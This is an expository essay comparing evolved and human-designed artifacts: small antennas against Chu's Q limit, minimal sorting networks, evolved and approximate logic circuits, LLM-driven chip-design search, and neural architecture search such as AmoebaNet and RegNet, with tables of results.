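No one knows how good an ST5 antenna could be. Comparisons are easier for antennas much smaller than a wavelength, because there is a lower bound on their quality factor, Q. Q compares the energy stored in the fields around an antenna with the energy it radiates in each cycle. An antenna with a high Q works well only near one frequency. As a rule of thumb, an antenna's usable bandwidth is about its operating frequency divided by Q.

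Lan Jen Chu showed in 1948 that shrinking an antenna forces its Q up. In the form that engineers now use, the minimum for a simple antenna without losses is

Q = 1/(ka)³ + 1/(ka),

where a is the radius of the smallest sphere that encloses the antenna and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. When ka is small the first term dominates, so halving the antenna's size raises the minimum Q almost eightfold.

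| ka | Radius, in wavelengths | Minimum Q | Approximate bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 1,010 | 0.1% |

The evolved ST5 antenna was about 3 cm across, the size of a half-dollar coin, and transmitted at a wavelength of 3.5 cm. Its ka was around 2.7, which gives a minimum Q of about 0.4, so the limit did not restrict it.

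Losses complicate the comparison. An antenna that turns some of its power into heat has a lower Q and a wider bandwidth, but it also sends a weaker signal. Orban Microwave's *Basics of Electrically Small Antennas* (2024) describes an antenna that has a Q of 916 on its own. Tuning it takes an inductor with a Q of 50 and a capacitor with a Q of 150, which bring the Q of the whole system down to 36. This widens the bandwidth, but only 36/916, or about 4%, of the power is radiated. A fair comparison therefore needs antennas of the same size and similar efficiency.

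A wire bent into the right shape can resonate at the desired frequency without lossy tuning parts. In 2002, Edward Altshuler used a genetic algorithm to search for such shapes and found tangled wires similar to those that later flew on ST5. In 2005, Hosung Choo, Robert Rogers and Hao Ling used a genetic algorithm to find a set of designs with the best available trade-offs between bandwidth, efficiency and size. They then built several of them and compared the results with the theoretical limit.

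Meanwhile, Steven Best designed a small antenna by reasoning about the problem. His folded spherical helix, published in 2004, has several wires that wind from pole to pole over the surface of a sphere. The number of turns sets the resonant frequency, and the number of wires adjusts the antenna's resistance to suit an ordinary cable. Its Q came within 1.5 times Chu's limit. At 300 MHz, a sphere 8 cm across has a minimum Q of about 68, so a design at 1.5 times the limit would have a Q of about 102 and a bandwidth of about 3 MHz instead of the ideal 4.4 MHz.

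Chu assumed that no energy is stored inside the sphere, but wires on the surface of an air-filled sphere always store some there. H. L. Thal calculated in 2006 that the real minimum Q for small antennas of this kind is about 1.5 times Chu's, which lowers the maximum bandwidth by about a third. Best had already reached that minimum, so a genetic algorithm with the same sphere and materials could match his Q but could not noticeably beat it.

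A later search by Sungkyun Lim and Ling produced a design close to the human one. They started their genetic algorithm from helix shapes that people had already devised, rather than letting it bend wires freely, and it selected a spherical helix. This supports Best's design. It also suggests how much the encoding matters, since a few straight segments of wire can't cover a sphere evenly.

### "Wire segments in all directions"

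Some antenna engineers disapprove of evolving wire antennas. In the *Small Antenna Handbook*, Hansen and Collin (2011) complain that it has become fashionable to design wire antennas with an optimiser, "almost independent of good physics or high-quality performance". They cite work by Altshuler and Linden and by Choo's group.

They object on physical grounds. Suppose the useful current in a small antenna runs vertically. In a tangle of wire, much of the current runs sideways, first one way and then the other, and the sideways parts tend to cancel. The sideways sections of wire radiate little but still have resistance, so they waste power. Where the cancellation is incomplete, the antenna emits waves with the wrong polarisation. They add that packing a long wire into a small space can make it resonate, but the bandwidth is generally narrow.

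This criticism is strong against a search that rewards little besides resonance, but weaker against the work of Choo's group, whose algorithm scored bandwidth and efficiency directly. A lossy or narrow-band tangle would therefore have lost to any better shape in the population. The remaining objection would be that the encoding could not represent any very good shapes, and the spherical helix supports that objection.

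It doesn't easily apply to the ST5 antenna, which was not small compared with its wavelength. The fitness function counted only gain in the correct circular polarisation, so power radiated in the wrong one added nothing to the score. A crooked wire can be a physically sound design if the task requires radiation in many directions at once.

Non-evolutionary methods can also produce crooked wires. In a talk to a Californian amateur radio club, the antenna engineer Steve Stearns showed the NASA antennas and then found his own shapes with Nelder–Mead, an optimiser that moves a small cluster of trial designs by fixed geometric rules, without mutation or selection. In *The Best Shape for a Wire Antenna*, Stearns (2025) looked for the single bent wire with the highest gain in one direction. The best straight wire reaches 5.18 dBi (decibels relative to an antenna that radiates equally in all directions).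 A bent wire 1.5 wavelengths long reached 7.13 dBi, and one 3.4 wavelengths long, shaped something like a pair of antlers, reached 10.83 dBi.

Others had already worked on the 1.5-wavelength case. David Cheng and C. H. Liang described the wire with equations in 1982 and got about 7 dBi, and a 2010 design by R. Rabelo and M. Terada reached 7.15 dBi. When different methods give gains within a few hundredths of a decibel of each other, the shape is probably close to the best available, and the choice of optimiser matters little. Stearns also points to an array that Friedrich Landstorfer published in 1976, whose three curved elements perform about as well as ten straight ones in a conventional design. That saves more parts than anything in the ST5 papers, which came decades later.

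### Automated design since then

Antenna designers now use optimisers routinely, and choosing a basic layout is often the slowest part of the work. Koziel, Pietrenko-Dabrowska and Szczepanski, in *Versatile unsupervised design of antennas using flexible parameterization and computational intelligence methods*, write that an expert typically spends many weeks on it and can consider only a few options. They automate the layout as well as the dimensions, using a description that can represent many kinds of antenna. The ST5 group chose the basic layout itself, settling on four arms of bent wire.

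Engineers still use genetic algorithms to design antennas. In one recent project, a genetic algorithm builds dipole-like antennas from primitive shapes, and the developers score each design by simulating the science experiment it will serve. They previously scored designs on how closely they matched a given gain pattern. The change addresses the problem that made the ST5 comparison awkward, which was that one team followed the written requirements while the other followed what the managers wanted.

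The larger change has been in the time needed to test designs. A full electromagnetic simulation of one candidate can be slow, and a search may need thousands. Many groups therefore train a surrogate model, often a neural network, on a limited number of simulations and use its predictions to evaluate most candidates. Training the surrogate is not evolutionary, and the search that uses it can rely on either an evolutionary algorithm or gradients, which show how to adjust each dimension of the antenna to improve its score.

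Radio-frequency chip design has changed in the same way. At the end of 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and its collaborators described a method for designing the metal structures that guide and radiate signals on very high-frequency chips. Engineers usually start from a small set of regular templates and adjust their dimensions. The Princeton group trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of almost arbitrary patterns of metal, and reported that it could then produce designs within minutes. The speed comes from the neural network, although the patterns look as strange as the ST5 antenna and people may well describe them as evolved. Training the network required a large set of conventional simulations, which should be counted, along with the training itself, in the computation used to design every chip made with it.

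## Who wins when the parts can be counted?

A sorting network is easier to judge than an antenna. It either sorts every list of a given length or it doesn't, and its size is the number of compare-and-swap steps, called comparators. For short lists, mathematicians have proved the minimum number of comparators needed. Engineers use sorting networks in graphics processors, FPGAs and cryptographic protocols, so a smaller one has practical value.

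### Counting comparators

A network for n values has n lines, numbered from 0, and each comparator joins two of them. The comparator (0,2) puts the smaller of its two values on line 0 and the larger on line 2. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* lists the best networks for up to 32 inputs, and other researchers use the list as their reference. The table shows how the four-input network from that list sorts the values 4, 2, 3 and 1.

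| Stage | Comparators | Line 0 | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | (0,2) and (1,3) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | (0,1) and (2,3) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Layer 3 | (1,2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

After the second layer, the smallest value is always on line 0 and the largest on line 3, so only the middle two can still be out of order. Comparators in the same layer use different lines, so they can work at the same time. The network has a size of five comparators, which determines how much hardware it needs, and a depth of three layers, which determines how long it takes.

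Four comparators are not enough to sort four values. Four different values can arrive in 24 orders, and the network has to rearrange each order differently. A comparator either swaps its values or leaves them alone, so four comparators can produce at most 2⁴ = 16 rearrangements.

D. C. Van Voorhis published a stronger argument for larger networks in 1972. Trace the smallest value from its starting line to line 0. The routes from the n possible starting lines join in pairs at comparators, like the players' paths through a knockout tournament, so at least one route passes through log₂ n comparators, rounded up. If we remove that route and its comparators, the rest of the network must still sort the other n − 1 values. So if S(n) is the smallest possible size,

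S(n) ≥ S(n − 1) + ⌈log₂ n⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Three inputs need three comparators, so four inputs need at least 3 + 2 = 5.

Tests can also prove that a network sorts correctly. A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort every other list, so 2ⁿ tests are enough for a network with n inputs. That means 16 tests for four inputs and 65,536 for sixteen.

### Up to 16 inputs

For every size up to 12 inputs, people designed a sorting network that has been proved to use the fewest possible comparators, so an evolutionary algorithm can match these designs but can't improve on their comparator counts. In *Sorting nine inputs requires twenty-five comparisons*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues used a computer to rule out every nine-input network with 24 comparators, which proved that Robert Floyd's 1964 network was optimal. Their result implied that Abraham Waksman's 10-input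 network of 1969, with 29 comparators, was optimal too. Jannis Harder proved the minimums for 11 and 12 inputs in 2020, according to the status page *Optimal sorting networks*.

The most famous contest is over networks with 16 inputs. In 1962 R. C. Bose and R. J. Nelson published a general method that needed 65 comparators for this size, and conjectured that no network could use fewer. Kenneth Batcher got the number down to 63 in 1964, as did Floyd and Donald Knuth independently. In 1969 G. Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year M. W. Green designed one by hand with 60. Nobody has found a smaller one since.

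Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to evolve a network as small as Green's on a Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors. The encoding could express networks of 60 to 120 comparators. Most of the best human networks began with the same 32 comparators, so Hillis started every network in the initial population with these and chose the rest at random. A network's score was the share of test lists it sorted correctly.

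With 65,536 candidates and up to 5,000 generations, a run could test about 328 million networks. The best had 65 comparators, no improvement on Bose and Nelson's method. Hillis identified two problems. The population settled on a few decent designs and could not improve them without first making them worse, and after a few generations almost every network passed most of the tests, so their scores barely differed.

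Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored well when the network at the same location failed to sort them. If many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exploited it multiplied, and those networks lost their advantage. This produced a network with 61 comparators, fewer than Batcher's and Shapiro's but one more than Green's. The first 32 comparators came from human designs, so the search had to find the other 29, compared with 28 for Green.

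Later programs reached 60 comparators. One of Dobbelaere's searches found a network with the same size, depth and last three layers as Green's. Van Voorhis's rule, applied to the proved minimum of 39 comparators for 12 inputs, gives a lower bound of 55 for 16 inputs. In April 2025 Dobbelaere raised that bound to 57 with a tighter version of the argument, so Green's network has at most three more comparators than necessary.

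Evolution has one clear win in this range. In 1995, Hugues Juillé's evolutionary search set the record for 13 inputs with 45 comparators. The proved lower bound is 44, so a better design could save at most one comparator.

### From 17 to 64 inputs

Above 16 inputs, evolution has weaker human designs to beat. Valsalam wrote in 2010 that the best known networks for these sizes were merges of smaller ones. To sort 32 values this way, a designer sorts two halves of 16 with Green's network and then merges them with a standard pattern of 65 comparators, for a total of 60 + 60 + 65 = 185. This method is general, and an expert who spent a year on 32 inputs alone might find a better network.

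Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks*, beat the recipe by exploiting symmetry. The four-input network above is symmetric because if we turn it upside down, so that line 0 becomes line 3 and line 1 becomes line 2, (0,2) becomes (1,3) and the network stays the same. Valsalam and Miikkulainen used the symmetry of the sorting problem to split it into a series of easier goals. They built networks greedily, goal by goal, and then used an evolutionary algorithm to learn which comparators tend to occur in small networks. This removed one or two comparators from the records for 17, 18, 19, 20 and 22 inputs, though it is unclear who was first at 17, because Dobbelaere credits a network of the same size, 71 comparators, to a 2009 dissertation by Sherenaz Al-Haj Baddar. They matched the record for most other input counts below 24 but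 fell short of it at 15.

Most of the current records come from a simpler program. Dobbelaere's *SorterHunter* describes an evolutionary search that keeps one network at a time and has no crossover. It starts by adding random comparators until the network sorts. It then copies the network and mutates the copy by, for example, deleting a comparator, swapping two of them or moving one end of a comparator to another line. If the copy still sorts every list, it replaces the original. The program occasionally inserts an extra comparator, which makes the network temporarily worse but may lead to a smaller one.

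SorterHunter has a population of one, so it is close to the hill climbing that the NASA group used on its later antenna. Researchers, including Dobbelaere, commonly count such methods as evolutionary. But the program's success is not evidence that crossover or large populations help, though people often think evolution's power comes from them.

The table compares the smallest evolved networks with the smallest that people have designed by hand or with a merging recipe. For more than 32 inputs, the minimum comes from applying Van Voorhis's rule to Dobbelaere's figure for 32.

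| Inputs | Human design | Evolved | Saving | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 39 | 39 | none | 39 |
| 16 | 60 | 60 | none | 57 |
| 24 | 123 | 120 | 2.4% | 100 |
| 28 | 156 | 155 | 0.6% | 123 |
| 32 | 185 | 185 | none | 147 |
| 40 | 269 | 265 | 1.5% | 195 |
| 48 | 349 | 346 | 0.9% | 243 |
| 56 | 439 | 438 | 0.2% | 291 |
| 64 | 521 | 521 | none | 339 |

SorterHunter holds the size records for 18 to 29, 33 to 48 and 54 to 56 inputs. Merging recipes hold or share the records for 30 to 32, 49 to 53 and 57 to 64.

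The savings are small, and some of the ties rely heavily on human designs. The 64-input network, for example, starts with sixteen 4-input networks and four 16-input ones, which account for 320 of its 521 comparators. The proved lower bound for 64 inputs is so far below the record that nobody can tell how close people or programs have come to the best possible network.

### Why search fades as networks grow

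With 16 lines, there are 120 possible comparators and about 10¹²⁵ sequences of 60 comparators. With 64 lines, there are 2,016 possible comparators and about 10¹⁷²² sequences of 521. Many of these sequences are equivalent, but the vast majority don't sort, and neither do most mutants of a network that does. Testing also gets slower, because each extra input doubles the number of lists in a full test. That number is about 4.3 billion for 32 inputs and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64.

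SorterHunter avoids most of this testing by fixing the opening comparators. A good opening turns many lists into the same partly sorted pattern, so the program has to test the rest of the network only on the patterns that remain. However, the search can never find a network that opens differently. The user can supply the opening or let a simple greedy procedure choose it, and Dobbelaere expects that a better way of choosing would help a lot.

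Merging recipes don't have this difficulty, because they reuse smaller networks that already work, and a single proof covers every size. Thompson thought evolution could do without this modular approach. Some researchers have borrowed the idea by evolving a rule for enlarging a network instead of the network itself, so one rule can produce networks of many sizes.

The record for 31 inputs looked like an easy target because it is the 32-input network with one line removed. In *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), LLM agents picked this size from Dobbelaere's list and tried to get below 180 comparators. They wrote evolutionary programs, one of which tested roughly 3.5 billion mutants in 48 minutes on four cores. None of the programs found a network with 179 comparators. The closest attempt fixed the first 60 comparators, which left 28,024 unsorted patterns, and rearranged the other 119 until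 only one pattern was still unsorted.

The agents had also set the overall scoring backwards, so a smaller network would have scored worse. This probably made no difference, because their programs searched directly for networks with 179 comparators. The attempt cost only $7.59 and every search started from the existing record, so its failure is weak evidence that 180 is the minimum.

Other search methods compete with evolution here. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) reduced the depth record for 27 and 28 inputs from 14 layers to 13 by combining a greedy construction with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether any combination of 0s and 1s satisfies a logical formula.

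### Evolving logic circuits

Few logic circuits of useful size have a known minimum gate count, but anyone can count the gates in a given design. The usual way to evolve logic circuits is Cartesian genetic programming (CGP), which Julian Miller and colleagues developed in the late 1990s. CGP writes a circuit as a list of integers. Each gate is described by three integers, two for the sources of its inputs and one for the function it computes. A gate can take its inputs only from the circuit's inputs or from gates earlier in the list, which rules out loops. The last few integers identify the gates that supply the outputs.

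A circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers, each between 0 and 3, has four inputs. Inputs 0 and 1 are the low and high bits of one number, and inputs 2 and 3 are those of the other. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of them is.

| Gate | Inputs | Function | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 2 | AND | lowest bit of the answer |
| 5 | 1, 2 | AND | intermediate |
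| 6 | 0, 3 | AND | intermediate |
| 7 | 1, 3 | AND | intermediate |
| 8 | 5, 6 | XOR | second bit |
| 9 | 5, 6 | AND | carry |
| 10 | 7, 9 | XOR | third bit |
| 11 | 7, 9 | AND | highest bit |

The output integers are 4, 8, 10 and 11. A mutation changes a few integers at random. Suppose one changes the last output from 11 to 9. Gate 9 gives 1 only when all four input bits are 1, and gate 7 also gives 1 in that case, so gates 9 and 11 always give the same output. The circuit still multiplies correctly, but nothing uses gate 11 any more, so the circuit has seven gates instead of eight, a saving that a careful engineer could also find.

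Gate 11 stays in the list, where mutations can rewire it without affecting the circuit until one of them reconnects it. In each generation, CGP typically makes four mutated copies of one parent, and the best copy replaces the parent if it is at least as good. Accepting ties lets the search drift among circuits of equal size while the unused gates keep changing, until a single mutation can improve the circuit.

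A program can check the small multiplier by trying all 16 combinations of inputs. A circuit with 50 inputs has about 10¹⁵ combinations, so Zdenek Vasicek and Sekanina used a SAT solver instead. They connected the parent and the mutant to the same inputs and compared each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 if they differ. The solver then searched for an input that makes any of these gates give 1. If there is none, the circuits are equivalent. Since a mutant differs from its parent in only a few places, the solver can skip much of the circuit.

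This method needs a working circuit to start from, so it can only improve existing designs. In 2011 Vasicek and Sekanina reported that, across a standard set of benchmark circuits, it produced versions with an average of 37.8% fewer gates than those from SIS, an academic synthesis tool that converts a description of what a circuit should do into gates. In 2015 Vasicek reported an average reduction of 34% across 100 circuits, after only 15 minutes of evolution on each.

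These savings are far larger than any in sorting networks, but the baseline is a tool's output, not an expert's design. It is a realistic baseline, because engineers now leave most gate-level work to such tools, though not a very demanding one. SIS dates from the early 1990s, and a general tool has to handle huge circuits quickly, whereas the evolutionary runs took extra time on each small one. Conventional tools also tend to make poor use of XOR gates, so part of the gain may come from giving CGP a better set of gates. A circuit with fewer gates also isn't necessarily faster or lower in power use, since gates differ in size and a signal may have to pass through more of them in a row.

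### Circuits that are allowed to be wrong

A designer can save more gates if the circuit doesn't have to be exact. In 2011, Parag Kulkarni, Puneet Gupta and Milos Ercegovac published a hand-designed 2-bit multiplier that gets 15 of the 16 products right but gives 7 for 3 × 3. In binary, 7 is 111 and 9 is 1001, so the circuit needs three output bits instead of four. Gates 4 to 7 in the table stay, an OR gate (which gives 1 if either input is 1) replaces gate 8, and gate 7 supplies the highest bit. The circuit therefore uses five gates instead of seven. Designers can build larger approximate multipliers from such blocks.

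Evolution is well suited to this kind of trade. A person has to think of a simplification and work out how much error it causes, but CGP can try thousands of odd changes and measure the error of each. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, so a program can test all of them. The user limits the average or worst error and rewards circuits that stay within the limit while using less area or power. In 2017 Vojtech Mrazek, Vasicek, Sekanina and a colleague released EvoApprox8b, a library of 430 approximate 8-bit adders and 471 approximate 8-bit multipliers, the latter evolved from six conventional ones. No multiplier in the library is worse than another on every measure, so a designer can choose how much accuracy to give up.

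Approximate circuits are used mainly in applications that tolerate small errors, such as image filters and neural networks, but the kind of error still matters. Mrazek and colleagues found that a multiplier for neural networks should give exactly zero when one input is zero, because zeros are common there and the errors would accumulate. An engineer would have to put that requirement into the fitness function.

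Comparing an approximate multiplier's power with that of an exact one mostly measures the benefit of a looser specification. The fair comparison is with other approximate designs that have the same error. One baseline is truncation, which leaves out the gates for the lowest bits. For a neural network, another is to retrain it to work with numbers that have fewer bits and then use a small exact multiplier. An evolved circuit that uses less power than both at the same final accuracy would be good evidence for evolution.

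### Language models and circuit code

Engineers usually write code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and a synthesis tool turns it into a circuit. Random mutations usually break such code, so older evolutionary methods were poorly suited to it. In LLM-driven evolutionary search, a language model writes the variations instead, and simulation and synthesis tools score them. Google's AlphaEvolve, one such system, proposed a small simplification that the company's engineers accepted for a chip.

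EvolVE, a system published in 2026, improved circuits from a national chip-design contest. It reduced the product of power, delay and area by 17% on average, and by 66% in the best case, compared with designs by contest entrants. Because this measure multiplies three quantities, the saving in each is smaller: if all three fell equally, 17% off the product would be about 6% off each, and 66% would be about 30%. Contest entrants are mostly students working to a deadline, so their designs are a weaker baseline than an experienced engineer's work.

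CktEvo, also from 2026, sets a harder task: improving complete open-source designs spread over many files, where a change in one file can cause problems in another. It reports average reductions of 2.8% in area and 7.9% in delay. The people who wrote these designs meant them to be used, so their work is a better comparison than contest entries. But they may not have tried hard to make the published versions small or fast.

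The largest saving comes from a design with no established record to beat. Ganesan had LLM agents rewrite an open-source tile for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. The tile has a grid of 64 units that each multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running sum. The agents cut the energy per multiplication by 77.7%, from 579 to 129 femtojoules, and the area by 55%, at the same clock speed.

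According to the agents' notes, they first sent each number directly along its row instead of copying it from unit to unit, used fewer bits for the running sums, and switched off the clock to idle parts of the circuit. These changes brought the energy down to 275 femtojoules, and sharing adders among four rows reduced it to 188. The agents then replaced a chain of registers, which moved every stored bit at each tick of the clock, with a buffer that writes each value once and leaves it in place. This and a similar change to the storage of the weights brought the energy to its final value of 129. Low-power chip designers have used most of these techniques for decades. An expert asked to save energy would have tried many of them, so the comparison mainly shows how much room for improvement the original design had left.

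The two tiles also may not meet the same specification. The agents' design assumes that the user always loads the weights in exactly eight clock cycles. The outputs matched bit for bit in simulation, but the simulations always loaded the weights in eight cycles, so they can't show what happens when loading takes more or fewer. The energy figures come from a simulated manufacturing process, not from a finished chip.

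The language models used in the search cost about $11. The new tile draws 7.7 milliwatts instead of 34.7. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a single tile would have to run for around 310 years to save $11 worth of electricity, but a chip with a thousand of them would do it in less than four months. The $11 excludes the computing time for the simulations and the work of Ganesan, who chose the problem and built the system that scored the designs.

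## Do evolved neural architectures need less computation than hand-designed ones?

Engineers can make a neural network more efficient by using a chip that needs fewer resources for each multiplication, or by changing the network so that it needs fewer multiplications. A network's architecture specifies which operations it applies to the data, how they connect, and how wide each layer is. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers those operations use. Neural architecture search automates the choice of architecture, and it takes a lot of computation because the only reliable way to score an architecture is to train a network that has it. Researchers usually measure the computation needed to run a network in multiply-adds, the number of times the network multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a total while processing one input.

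### How AmoebaNet evolved

For years, evolved image classifiers were less accurate than hand-designed ones. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal et al., 2018) introduced AmoebaNet-A, the first evolved classifier to surpass hand-designed ones in accuracy. Newer designs have long since overtaken it, but the method is simple and the experiment had better controls than most.

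People had already made many of the design decisions. The search space came from an earlier project at Google, and every network in it is a stack of modules called cells. Normal cells keep the image the same size and reduction cells shrink it. All the normal cells in a network share one design, as do all the reduction cells, so the search designs only two cells.

A cell starts with the outputs of the two cells before it and combines them in five steps. In each step it picks two of the results available so far, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the outcomes. The operations are standard ones, such as convolution, which slides a small filter across the image. The first step has two results to choose from and the fifth has six, so there are

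(2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 8⁵)² ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴

ways to write down one cell and about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to write down both, although many of these are equivalent.

The algorithm begins with 100 random architectures. It trains each one briefly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, and measures its accuracy on photographs held back from training. In each later cycle, it draws 25 networks at random from the population and copies the architecture of the most accurate one, usually with one change. The change either connects a step to a different earlier result or replaces one operation with another. The algorithm trains this child network from scratch, adds it to the population, and removes the oldest network, however accurate. There is no crossover. A run stops after 20,000 networks.

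Choosing parents this way is called tournament selection, which normally removes the worst of the networks drawn rather than the oldest. But training involves chance, so a mediocre architecture sometimes gets a lucky score. Under the usual rule, that network could stay for the whole run and fill the population with its descendants. If the algorithm instead removes every network after 100 more cycles, an architecture can last only if its descendants keep scoring well when retrained. The team called this age-based rule regularized evolution, and in small experiments it usually beat removing the worst network.

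One run used 450 graphics processors (GPUs) for about seven days, which is about 3,150 GPU-days, or just under four GPU-hours per network. The team ran this method and two others five times each, so the full comparison used about 15 times as much computation, plus the tuning runs.

### What the search bought

The team then enlarged the best architecture by hand, adding cells and widening layers, and retrained it on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

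| Network | Designed by | Multiply-adds (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet V2 | people | 13.2 | 80.4% |
| PolyNet | people | 34.7 | 81.3% |
| Dual-Path-Net-131 | people | 32.0 | 81.5% |
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 82.7% |
| PNASNet-5 | step-by-step search | 25.0 | 82.9% |
| AmoebaNet-A | evolution | 23.1 | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, largest | evolution | 104 | 83.9% |

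AmoebaNet-A was more accurate than Dual-Path-Net-131, the best hand-designed network in the comparison, and needed 28% fewer multiply-adds to run. The comparison left out SENet, a strong hand-designed network, because its designers had tested it on a different version of ImageNet. Two non-evolutionary searches did about as well as evolution, so the saving is evidence for searching this space of designs rather than for evolution in particular. Reaching the record accuracy of 83.9% with the same design took 4.5 times as much computation.

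The fitness function measured only accuracy, yet the evolved networks needed less computation than those that reinforcement learning found in the same experiment. (In reinforcement learning, a second network proposes architectures and learns from their scores.) Real and colleagues speculate that networks that train quickly enter the population sooner and so reproduce sooner. If so, the reduced computation was a by-product, as the small size of Thompson's circuit probably was.

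A later version, AmoebaNet-D, won a contest for the lowest ImageNet training cost. People designed it by manually extrapolating from the evolutionary run and then optimising the result for speed.

### Did selection matter, or only the search space?

In the AmoebaNet experiment, evolution and random sampling each tried 20,000 networks per run. Among networks that needed a similar amount of computation, those found by evolution were more accurate. Few other teams compared their search method with random sampling so thoroughly. One leading method was compared with a single random architecture, and another with the best of 24.

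Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, combined random sampling with weight sharing, in which candidates use weights from one large network that contains them all instead of each being trained separately. On CIFAR-10, this method reached an average error of 2.85% using 9.7 GPU-days. DARTS, a leading method that searches with gradients, reached 2.78% using 10 GPU-days when they ran it. An evolved network, AmoebaNet-B, had an error of 2.55%, but its search used about 325 times as much computation as the random search and a different search space. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods and could not reproduce any of them exactly from the released materials.

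*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) used an even weaker baseline, a single architecture drawn at random and trained. Over ten draws, the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.48%. Three well-known search methods did slightly better, averaging between 96.62% and 96.86%, and a fourth did worse, averaging 95.99%. Random architectures did nearly as well as those found by search because people had already excluded most of the bad designs from the search space.

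They also found that weight sharing ranks architectures unreliably. They compared its ranking with the ranking after separate training, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The result was 0.195 for image networks and −0.004 for language networks, so the searches had been selecting architectures by scores almost unrelated to their performance after separate training. When they trained the candidates separately, search beat random choice by a significant margin. None of the methods they tested was evolutionary, and the AmoebaNet runs trained every candidate separately, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to AmoebaNet.

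The point about search spaces does apply. Yang et al. (2020), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, found that the human-designed overall structure mattered more than the operations the search chose inside the cells.

Selection helps more when good designs are rare. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) reports that regularized evolution beat random sampling in most of the search spaces it covers, though it tied in one and lost in another. NASBench-101, a public table of 423,624 architectures with their accuracies, allows a stricter test because the best possible result is known. According to *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), the highest accuracy is 94.18%, and the best of 2,000 random draws averages 93.66%. Even with perfect measurement, the best of 2,000 draws would rank about 210th on average, so a good search has room to improve on it.

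How well evolution does against random sampling still depends on the search space. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), regularized evolution and random sampling each won on three of six tasks, which suggests that good candidates were common in that space too.

### Hand designs catch up

If the results depend so much on the search space, people might do better to improve the space. Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, began with about 10¹⁸ possible networks. They trained 500 random ones for a short time, looked for what the good ones had in common, and turned each pattern into a rule. One rule was that layers should get wider towards the end of the network. They sampled again under each new rule to check that the typical network had not got worse. Training 500 small networks took about as many operations as training ResNet-50, a standard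 network, five times.

The resulting family, RegNet, has only a few adjustable settings. In the final step, the team chose a network of a given size by drawing 25 random combinations of these settings and keeping the best.

A comparison of RegNet with EfficientNet trained both families in the same way. The EfficientNet models came from a reinforcement-learning search and a rule for enlarging the network it found.

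| Network | Multiply-adds (billions) | Error | Time for 64 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.4 | 24.9% | 34 ms |
| RegNetY-400MF | 0.4 | 25.9% | 19 ms |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 4.2 | 21.2% | 240 ms |
| RegNetY-4.0GF | 4.0 | 20.6% | 68 ms |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 9.9 | 21.5% | 504 ms |
| RegNetY-8.0GF | 8.0 | 20.1% | 113 ms |

EfficientNet, the searched network, was more accurate at the smallest size, and RegNet, the human-guided design, was more accurate at the larger ones. RegNet was faster at every size, even where the multiply-adds were equal. EfficientNet produces larger intermediate results, which take a GPU more time to move in and out of memory, and a count of multiply-adds doesn't include that time. A search that minimises multiply-adds can therefore find a network that needs few of them but still runs slowly.

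Among small networks meant for phones, the evolved network was still slightly ahead. AmoebaNet-C had an error of 24.3% with 0.57 billion multiply-adds, against 24.5% for a RegNet with 0.60 billion. But AmoebaNet-C's figure came from its original paper, and most of the phone-sized networks were trained for longer, with various enhancements, while RegNet had a short, basic schedule. Such differences in training can matter more than the architecture. EfficientNet-B5's error was 16.7% in its original paper and 21.5% with RegNet's basic training. Much of the apparent progress between architectures, including part of AmoebaNet's lead over older hand designs, may have come from better training.

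Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, measured the effects of training and architecture separately. They started with ResNet-50, a hand-designed network from 2015, and raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 78.8% by modernizing only the training. They then changed the architecture one feature at a time, borrowing ideas from a newer type of network, and kept the computation per image roughly constant. The final design, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%.

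When trained only on the standard ImageNet set, the searched EfficientNetV2-L reached 85.7% accuracy with 53 billion multiply-adds, while the closest hand-designed ConvNeXt needed 101 billion to reach 85.5%. When both networks had extra training on about 14 million images, ConvNeXt-B matched EfficientNetV2-L at 86.8% using 45 billion. Liu and colleagues list RegNet among the networks that came from architecture search, although its designers describe the process as close to manual design. The boundary between the two is blurred because human designers also run many experiments and keep what works. Nobody reports how much computation those experiments use.

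### The Evolved Transformer and its carbon bill

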